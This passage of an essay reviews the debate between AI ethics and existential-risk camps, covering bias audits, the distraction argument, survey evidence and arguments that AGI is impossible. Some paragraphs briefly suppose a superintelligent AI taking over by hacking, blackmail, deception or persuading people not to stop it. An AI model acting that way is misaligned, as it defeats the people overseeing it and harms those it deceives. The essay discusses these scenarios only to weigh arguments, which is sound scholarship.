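One of their cases was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, and the program learned to classify them as low-risk. Someone who knew the hospital's rules might have found this mistake, which a programmer could not have found from the code alone. Crawford and Calo therefore wanted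 lawyers, sociologists and the people affected to examine a system at every stage, including the decision whether to build it. They asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this work.

### What the critics measured

By 2018 the field had two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT). At the first FAccT meeting, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research presented *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one standard test collection and 86.2% in another, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well on average. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries,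 and counted the errors for each group.

| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's average error was only 6.3%, but its program got one darker-skinned woman in five wrong. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later repeated the test, the error for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. In the earlier formula, *p* was 1, because the harm had already happened, and *r* was large, because companies fixed much of the problem soon after somebody measured it. Nobody working on superintelligence could point to anything similar, which was roughly Michael Littman's complaint. But the harm in this test was small. Guessing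 someone's sex wrongly matters mainly because police and border agencies use related software to identify people.

The reoffending program was a more serious problem and harder to fix. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had marked 44.9% of the black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones as higher risk. The company that sold it replied that any given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were true. Researchers soon proved that if the records show one group reoffending more often than another, no imperfect score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal rates of both false alarms and missed reoffenders. More accurate predictions would shrink the problem, but somebody would still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more. This supports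 Crawford and Calo's view that engineers cannot settle such questions alone.

### Three premises

The distraction argument, as Crawford and later critics made it, runs roughly like this:

1. Attention and money for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk draws them away from the harms that AI already causes.
3. Existential risk is speculative, whereas those harms are documented.

So people should spend less on existential risk and more on present harms.

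Capability skepticism can enter the argument only through the third premise, which doesn't require it. "Speculative" may mean that AGI probably won't arrive, but it may also mean that nobody has shown AGI would be dangerous, or that nobody knows how to prepare for it. A person who expects AGI within ten years can hold either of the last two views. The third premise can also be replaced, for instance by the principle that people who are being wronged today have first claim on help. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses the term "deferred justice" for the worry behind this principle, which is that society will never get to equality if it waits until it has dealt with every speculative risk.

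Some critics did rely on doubts about AI's abilities. In 2022 Raji and colleagues published a paper on how often AI products fail to work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite it for the argument that fears of losing control assume machines that work better than many of those in use. That criticism is fair for much of the software that governments have bought, but it has little bearing on the systems that AI companies hope to build.

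*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) has a more ambitious version. It contrasts large present harms, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, with the absence, after sixty years, of any AI that repeatedly improved itself or schemed against people. That record, it concludes, "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near term. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

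The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2025 counts against the hypothesis that advanced AI is dangerous only to the extent that the hypothesis made that absence surprising. People who feared self-improving AI mostly expected it once machines could do AI research about as well as people, so they too would have predicted sixty years without a catastrophe. If they gave that outcome a 90% chance and their opponents gave it 100%, someone who initially thought the hypothesis 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 47%. The paper acknowledges that the record to 2025 does not rule out later acceleration, and within a year AI companies were reporting that they used their models for a growing share of their own research.

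The philosopher Huw Price had a more general reply to critics who called the risk "speculative". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* he argued that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. His rough standard was commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or around one per ten million flights. He thought a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. In his view, anyone who dismisses the danger, expert or not, therefore carries the heavier burden of proof and has to show that the risk is tiny, not just that it is unproven.

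Price is right about the burden of proof, but his argument shows only that existential risk deserves attention. It doesn't settle whether the next million dollars should go to reducing that risk. A critic who thinks early safety research achieves almost nothing can accept everything Price wrote and still choose to fund audits of sentencing software.

The second premise is a causal claim that nobody had tested in these years. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gave their impression that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from pressing issues, and one pointed out that such stories being easy to tell does not make what they describe the greatest risk. The sums of money were also modest. Musk's $10 million for safety research in 2015 was less than 1% of what the US government spent on unclassified AI research that year, and he probably would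 not otherwise have given it to people who studied bias. If Crawford and Calo were short of funds, ordinary research to make AI more capable was a much bigger competitor for money than safety research.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known work of the present-harms critics appeared in March 2021, and it became famous partly because of a dispute at Google. Gebru had moved there and helped to lead the company's AI ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper, nine days before the FAccT conference accepted it. (Google said that she had resigned.)

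In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and the paper's claim about meaning comes from linguistics. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model learns only from forms, by predicting which ones come next, so in their view it never has access to the meanings. They argued that when it produces text, it has nothing to communicate and no idea of its reader. They called it a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to words coming from a person.

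Bender and colleagues cited experiments as well as theory to support this. In one, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments. They found that it relied on words such as "not" that hinted at the right answer. When they rewrote the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

The experiments and the theory have aged differently. Results like Niven and Kao's are about particular models, and newer models pass much harder tests. The theoretical claim covers any system that learns from form alone, and no test score can refute it. But this protection is costly. If a machine can translate, write working programs and explain a proof while understanding nothing, then its lack of understanding no longer predicts what it will be unable to do. (Many current models also learn from images,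 and from rewards for getting answers right, so "form alone" no longer quite describes them.)

Most of the paper is about harm. UW News, the university's news service, introduced it by mentioning racism and environmental damage. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive way of developing a language model had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of English-language models. Engineers at Google later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high for their own data centers. Bender and colleagues also warned that text from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already have power, and that companies were collecting more of it than anyone could document. A model trained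 on such text may repeat slurs and stereotypes, or leak personal information. Extremists could use it to fill message boards with posts from imaginary supporters.

Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues feared that more fluent programs would make such errors harder to notice, because smooth prose gives the reader no hint of a mistake.

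In this paper, then, the lack of understanding is a source of danger. Some readers instead found "stochastic parrot" reassuring. They reasoned that a parrot does not think, and that something that does not think cannot outwit anybody and is nothing to fear. Bender and colleagues did give some support to the first part of this. They doubted that beating language tests with ever larger models brought anyone closer to machines that understand language, and asked whether researchers had been "led down the garden path". This was capability skepticism about a method, and the readers themselves drew the weak inference from it to safety. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that is very good at reaching its goals, and chess programs have beaten every human player for years without understanding anything in Bender's sense.

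Other readers took the paper as an attack on safety work. Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite it as a critique of longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a top moral priority. But the dangers it discusses do not include superintelligence or human extinction. Its closest argument is that the race for bigger language models was a distraction, because researchers who chased high scores with large models had less time for other approaches and for languages other than English.

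Some people on the safety side made a similar mistake about AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that they dismissed the whole field as "AI capability deniers", and call this an oversimplification. The label has some basis for Bender, but it doesn't fit Buolamwini, whose results on face analysis don't depend on any belief about AGI.

### Testing the second premise

When open letters in 2023 warned of extinction, Gebru, Bender and others replied that existential risk was a distraction, and often added that such warnings advertised AI companies' products. By then the argument was common enough that two political scientists in Zurich tested part of it.

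Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower.

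| Effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points | Study 1 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2 (3,000 in the US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

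The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People who read headlines about existential threats became more likely to think AI could cause them. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

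The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the distraction argument predicts but which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3. The figures given for Study 3 imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the result to mean that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same sitting, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger as highly as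 they liked, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose among them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accordingly read the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, and regard funding, expertise and regulators' agendas as open questions.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the institutional side of the distraction argument. Drawing on newspaper articles and blog posts, they reconstructed it as a claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of existential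 risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear of AI. On legislation, they noted that California's governor had vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks while signing several on deepfakes. They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", though they granted that some trade-offs between addressing existential risks and present harms were real.

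This is a good answer to anyone who says politicians have forgotten about present harms. It is a weaker answer to the claim that they would have done more about those harms if existential risk had received less attention, because a list of laws that passed doesn't show which others would have passed. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The reconstruction has no premise about how capable AI will become. It concludes only that existential risk distracts people, and anyone arguing that people should stop talking about existential risk would also need the third premise.

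Swoboda and colleagues examined two further arguments that also don't depend on capability skepticism. The first is that AI can destroy humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, which society has reason to work on anyway. They replied that without studying the extreme scenarios, nobody would know which failings matter most. The second is that superintelligence may come, but people would have many chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", which works only if everyone who could build one follows it. Swoboda and colleagues thought the chances to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence matter much more than later ones, because a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion might talk them out of stopping it.

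If worries about extinction and present harms compete for the public's attention, present harms may well have the advantage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to build public support for AI governance, found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilization, while concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. On that evidence, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a reason to talk about unemployment.

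### Two fields that seldom meet

People were trying to reconcile the two camps before the quarrel became well known. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that today's decisions about AI could heavily constrain later choices, so work on near-term problems is partly work on long-term ones. The following year Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed several separate questions, including how capable a system is, how certain its harm is and how extreme that harm would be.

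These appeals had little visible effect on who worked with whom. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, that figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the structure of the network. The separation was also incomplete, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the distraction argument is one cause of the divide, along with engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into code, but co-authorship data cannot confirm either.

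Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They used a language model to rate how far each one engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the ratings themselves. 95.4% of the papers had no real engagement. Of the rest, 72 presented the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them and only 32 attacked the other field. The attacks made up 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers. So the distraction argument, though prominent in op-eds, hardly features in the critics' own research.

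Both pairs of researchers want the two fields to work on shared problems. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model can pass only if it both resists attempts to misuse it and treats different groups fairly. They also propose conferences with reviewers from both fields and an exchange of methods. For example, auditors could search for bias with the tools safety researchers use to look inside a neural network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying where safeguards conflict, since filters that stop a model from producing abuse can also make it worse at handling text about minorities. They expect some disputes to remain. Safety researchers tend to see a freely downloadable model as an opportunity for misuse, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask who gets shut out if a few companies keep all the models to themselves.

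The largest opportunity they found concerns tests. Researchers in both fields complain that the standard tests of AI systems often fail to measure what their makers say they measure. Auditors need better tests to find out whether a program is fair, and safety researchers need them to find out whether it is deceiving people. "Stochastic Parrots" made an early version of this complaint about BERT's scores.

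## 2016 to 2023: arguments that AGI is impossible

In 2016 the AI100 panel doubted that superhuman robots were even possible, but gave no reason. Over the following years several other people gave reasons why AGI, or something close to it, could never exist. If they are right, nobody has to ask how long safety work takes or whether it distracts from present harms. But most of them argued that one particular thing is impossible, such as a conscious machine or explosive growth in intelligence, and a machine might do great damage without it.

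Arguments that AGI is impossible are a small part of the case against worrying about AI. Of the 35 objections Yampolskiy listed in his 2021 review, only a few are claims that something about advanced AI is impossible. He answered those briefly, replying, for example, that limits on self-improvement are not reassuring if they lie above human ability. In 2023, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy gave impossibility claims their own section, and replied mainly that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible in the past. That is a reason to distrust such claims in general, but some are correct, such as the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. The reply doesn't show what is wrong with any particular claim about AI.

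Both reviews come from opponents of the skeptics and are biased against them. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the skeptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes the arguments are wrong. Their comparisons with science denial are unfair to people who doubt superintelligence, because climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records and there are no comparable measurements of superintelligence. Yampolskiy partly concedes this by calling doubts about future systems "skepticism" and keeping "denial" for doubts about existing ones. He also discloses that he would benefit as a safety researcher if his field grew, and as a human being from human survival. Both reviews use the Pascal's mugging argument again, multiplying even the tiniest chance of superintelligence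 by an infinite stake.

### Bishop: machines without minds

Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI would redesign itself faster and faster until it superseded people. Mark Bishop replied in a 2016 book chapter, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, that computers will never match the whole human mind. Bishop, then a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, thought computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight.

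Bishop calls his argument about consciousness "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a robot feels something because its computer runs a certain program. On a fixed input, the run is a series of states. A cup of tea also passes through a series of states, and with a suitable code, anyone can match each one to a state of the computer. If running the program were enough for feeling, the tea would feel too, and so would everything else. Bishop finds this absurd, so he rejects machine consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that a program also determines what the computer would have done on other inputs, and the tea follows no such rule.

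Bishop's argument about understanding relied on John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined following a program's instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers would be perfect, but he would not understand a word of Chinese. Bishop's argument about insight drew on the physicist Roger Penrose and Gödel's theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, but a machine bound by the rules cannot prove it.

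Only Penrose's argument would limit what a machine can do. Searle assumes that the program converses perfectly, so if he is right, a machine could talk to people as well as anybody without understanding them. Penrose's argument has a well-known gap. To know that Gödel's statement is true, the mathematician must know that the rules are consistent, and a machine can also prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. Machines now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

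Bishop concluded that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone. This was true in chess for some years after computers overtook the world champion, but today the person adds little or nothing.

He then argued that a robot without understanding, consciousness or insight cannot form goals of its own, and that any goal it seems to have is really its designer's. He asked "on what basis would a robot set out to subjugate mankind" unless an engineer programmed it to. Bostrom's argument is consistent with this, because a machine can do harm by pursuing its designer's goal too well. Greater skill would not correct the goal. As Russell points out, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Whether the machine feels anything makes no difference either, as with Ng's point about sentience.

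Bishop himself did not think AI was safe. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and he called armed robots a real "existential threat" because of what he named artificial stupidity. His light-hearted example was a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that in 2011 raised the price of a book about flies to about $23.7 million. One program kept setting its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at 0.998 times, so each round raised both prices by about 27%.

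Neither program had a mind, and the escalation didn't require one. Bishop feared the same sort of escalation on the border between North and South Korea, where the South had installed robots with machine guns in 2010. People still operated those robots remotely, but he thought that if both sides let such machines act alone, a minor incursion might end in nuclear war. Even that would probably not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but Bishop still feared machines that he believed would never think.

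### Kelly: no single scale of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objected to the word "superhuman". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay that he also posted on his blog, The Technium, he made five claims:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either, because every design involves trade-offs.
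3. Only something very like brain tissue can think like a brain at the same speed, and making it would cost so much that it's cheaper to make a person.
4. Nothing physical is infinite, and the limit of intelligence may be close to the human level.
5. Intelligence alone doesn't produce progress, because experiments take time.

Kelly's best-known claim is about the dimensions of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anybody. Kelly expected machines to surpass people in many such ways, but he thought no single machine would surpass them in every way.

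Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it is meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. People gained power over them through a few abilities, such as planning and language, despite having a poorer memory for digits. In the same way, an AI would be dangerous if it outdid people at the abilities that matter in a conflict, such as strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers, even if it was worse than a squirrel at other tasks.

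Kelly was right that designs involve trade-offs, but a general system can still beat specialized ones. A single large language model now translates and writes programs better than the specialized software of 2017 did. His point about cost matters only if a machine has to think the way people do, but he expected useful AI to be as different from a human mind as an airplane is from a bird.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to the argument that intelligence has limits by saying that a machine well above human level would be dangerous enough. It wouldn't need infinite intelligence to outwit people. Kelly asked for evidence that humans are not already at the maximum. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the maximum, because a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

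He made a stronger argument against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer in a day or invent new weapons overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do harm, because hacking and blackmail require no new science.

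Kelly put the chance of a runaway superintelligence at "greater than zero" and agreed that people should engineer friendly AI. He objected only to letting such an unlikely danger guide science and policy. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some money but shouldn't govern city planning. That is sensible for a very small risk, but he never said how small he thought this one was. In a 2020 book, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about one in a million. Kelly's comparison works only if the risk from AI is similarly small, and showing that "smarter" is a vague word doesn't establish that.

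Others used his list to argue about priorities. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, called the five claims "pretty sensible objections". He thought it would take incredibly strong arguments to rank AI among the top existential threats, since nuclear war had almost happened several times and an AI catastrophe had never come close to happening.

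### Chollet: no explosion

In November 2017, François Chollet, the Google engineer who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." He argued that a superhuman AI could not quickly build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines far surpassed humans. He still expected superhuman AI, though some readers took the essay to say otherwise. He wrote that "civilization as a whole" would create it, over centuries.

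Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). He tried to show that Chollet's reasons against an intelligence explosion were bad, not to prove that one will happen.

Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He inferred that every intelligence is specialized: an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" are mostly patternless, like endless random coin flips, and that the real world has patterns. He used a rule from the mathematician Laplace to show how one method can be more general than another. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance that the next flip is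 heads as

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M + 1}{M + N + 2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about two thirds. The rule can estimate any coin's bias without prior knowledge of which way it leans, but it can't detect that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails. People notice this at once, and are in that sense more general than the rule. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine could not be more general than a person. He added that human intelligence is general enough for people to walk on the Moon, which an octopus can't do.

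Chollet also pointed out that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences among people are little evidence of what a different design could do. He compared this to chimpanzees, the smartest of which never built a rocket, though humans did. His favorite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days without studying any human games and became far better than any person. This shows what a different design can do at Go, but Go has fixed rules and a computer can play itself millions of times, which is not true of most of science.

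Bottlenecks gave Chollet a better argument. Scientists have used their discoveries to make better tools for centuries, yet in his view physics advanced no faster from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950. When one part of a system speeds up, some other part holds it back. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, though he blamed bureaucracy, and he pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially in spite of its bottlenecks. A standard formula from computing shows what they disagreed about. If nobody can hurry a share *b* of the work, and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

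$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{b + (1 - b)/s}$$

Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI progress might go 50 times faster. That implies that only about 2% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, cannot be sped up. If the share is actually 20%, progress can never go more than five times faster, however fast researchers think. Neither man had measured this share. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has since made a fuller case against explosive growth, arguing in part that good ideas become harder to find.

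Even if Chollet was right about all of this, superhuman AI would only take longer to arrive, because a machine that improves a little every year still passes human level eventually. Slow growth would give people more chances to notice problems and make it harder for one project to overpower everyone else. That is a good reason to lower *q*, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, in the earlier formula, but not to set it to zero.

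Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, took a similar position in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He agreed with Chollet that people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, although he thought science was speeding up. He saw no use in treating computers as a new conscious species. But he thought people could already build technology they understood too poorly to predict, and on whether to worry about that, he wrote, "I am with the alarmists".

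Chollet also warned, in a 2018 essay, that companies and governments could use AI to steer what people believe through their news feeds. Mind Matters (2018), a website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, gave a simpler account of his view, in which transcendence "will remain the stuff of movies".

### Landgrebe and Smith: brains too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, went further than Chollet. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they argued that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons:

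1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let the model run on a computer.
3. So no computer will ever equal human intelligence.

They defended the second premise at length. They argued that a planet's motion always follows the same few equations, but a brain keeps changing as it works, and its behavior depends on its surroundings. Data about its past are therefore a poor sample of its future, and machine learning depends on good samples. Conversation was one of their main examples, since the meaning of a remark can depend on everything two people have said and on what each of them wants. In a 2019 paper, they had already argued that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality".

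The book came out a few months before ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that chatbots still don't master dialogue in full generality, but they now hold most of the conversations that people want to have with them. If a machine can do that much without an exact model of a brain, it matters less that no such model is possible.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that a machine can equal human intelligence only if somebody models the system that produces it. Kelly's airplane is a good counterexample, because engineers matched and then surpassed birds by attaching propellers to a fixed wing, without modeling a bird. Approximate models are also often good enough. Weather forecasts for the next few days are useful even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day three months from now.

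In their book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, Landgrebe and Smith argued that the fear of AI is mistaken, because machines more powerful than people are impossible and so are machines that could "will" a takeover. The point about will is close to Bishop's point about goals and can be answered the same way. Their point about complexity is more useful. To take over the world, a machine would have to foresee how billions of people would react, and if Landgrebe and Smith are right, nothing can foresee that very far ahead. This is a fair objection to stories in which a superintelligence plans everything perfectly. But a machine would only have to plan better than its opponents, who would be just as unable to foresee events, and swindlers already deceive people without a complete model of the human mind.

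### Van Rooij and colleagues: a proof about learning

The most formal of these arguments began to circulate in August 2023 and appeared in a journal a year later. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation and that AGI is therefore possible in principle. They claimed to prove that nobody can produce it in practice by training a machine on examples of human behavior.

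They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any method of machine learning, including those that nobody has invented yet. She draws samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something that a person might do in it. From these she has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves at least slightly like a person. In the formal version, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out, her program must satisfy

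$$P\big(A(s) \text{ is humanlike}\big) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The probability is over situations drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, $B_s$ is the set of humanlike behaviors, those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction is the score the program would get by choosing at random. The program only has to beat that score by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get more complicated, though not too fast. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

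The bar is very low, and van Rooij and colleagues concluded that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows out of hand as *n* increases. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of samples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that either some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to tell which.
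2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result that makes this puzzle intractable, given standard assumptions.
3. Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient method of learning. She could run it on the puzzle's samples. If it produced a program that beat chance, the answer would be "some short program gets every answer right", and otherwise it would be the other one.
4. She would then have an efficient way to solve an intractable puzzle, which is a contradiction. So she has no such method.

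Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, found the flaw in the third step. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behavior, but in the proof she uses it on the puzzle's samples, which may come from any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on those samples. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no efficient method learns *everything* learnable in principle, and computer scientists had known roughly that since the 1980s.

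He showed that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out things machines already do. If "human behavior" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photos, the same steps lead to the conclusion that no machine can learn to classify the photos. Neural networks have done so since 2012. The steps would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

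Chollet had made much the same mistake with the "no free lunch" theorem. In both cases, a result about all possible problems has little bearing on the problems in this world, which have a lot of structure. For example, people play legal chess moves and mostly write grammatical sentences.

Guerzhoy considered how someone might repair the proof. They would need a mathematical definition of humanlike behavior, which nobody has, and would have to account for the built-in tendencies that make some learners good at particular tasks. The design of certain neural networks, for example, suits them to images, and children learn to behave like people within a few years, presumably because they start with suitable tendencies. Alternatively, someone might look for a part of human behavior that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no machine could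 learn to predict the result, but failing at that would hardly disqualify an AGI. Guerzhoy claimed only that nobody has proved human behavior unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

Even if the proof had been sound, it would not have shown how hard the problem is for situations of the length that people actually face. An intractability result describes only how the difficulty grows as situations get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues expected performance to stop improving as tasks got harder, and AGI to remain out of reach for at least a few decades. Those predictions may turn out to be true, but they don't follow from the theorem alone.

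Van Rooij and colleagues called present AI systems "decoys" that give people a distorted picture of their own minds, and objected to companies that call AGI inevitable. They did not conclude that AI is harmless. The trade magazine Computable told its Dutch-speaking readers that there would never be enough computing power to reach AGI by machine learning. The theorem is limited reassurance about safety, because it is about learning to act like a person from human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples and plays unlike any person, and no person can beat it.

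### Whether the arguments add up

Ord and colleagues pointed out that several independent arguments support a conclusion more strongly than one, so a reader who doubts each of these five might still find them impressive together. But two of them don't support the claim that AGI is impossible. Chollet expected superhuman AI, and Kelly expected machines to exceed people in many respects. The other three complement one another because they cover different cases. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if thinking is computation, nobody can learn the right program from human data. If it isn't, Bishop, or Landgrebe and Smith, may be right that no program can produce AGI.

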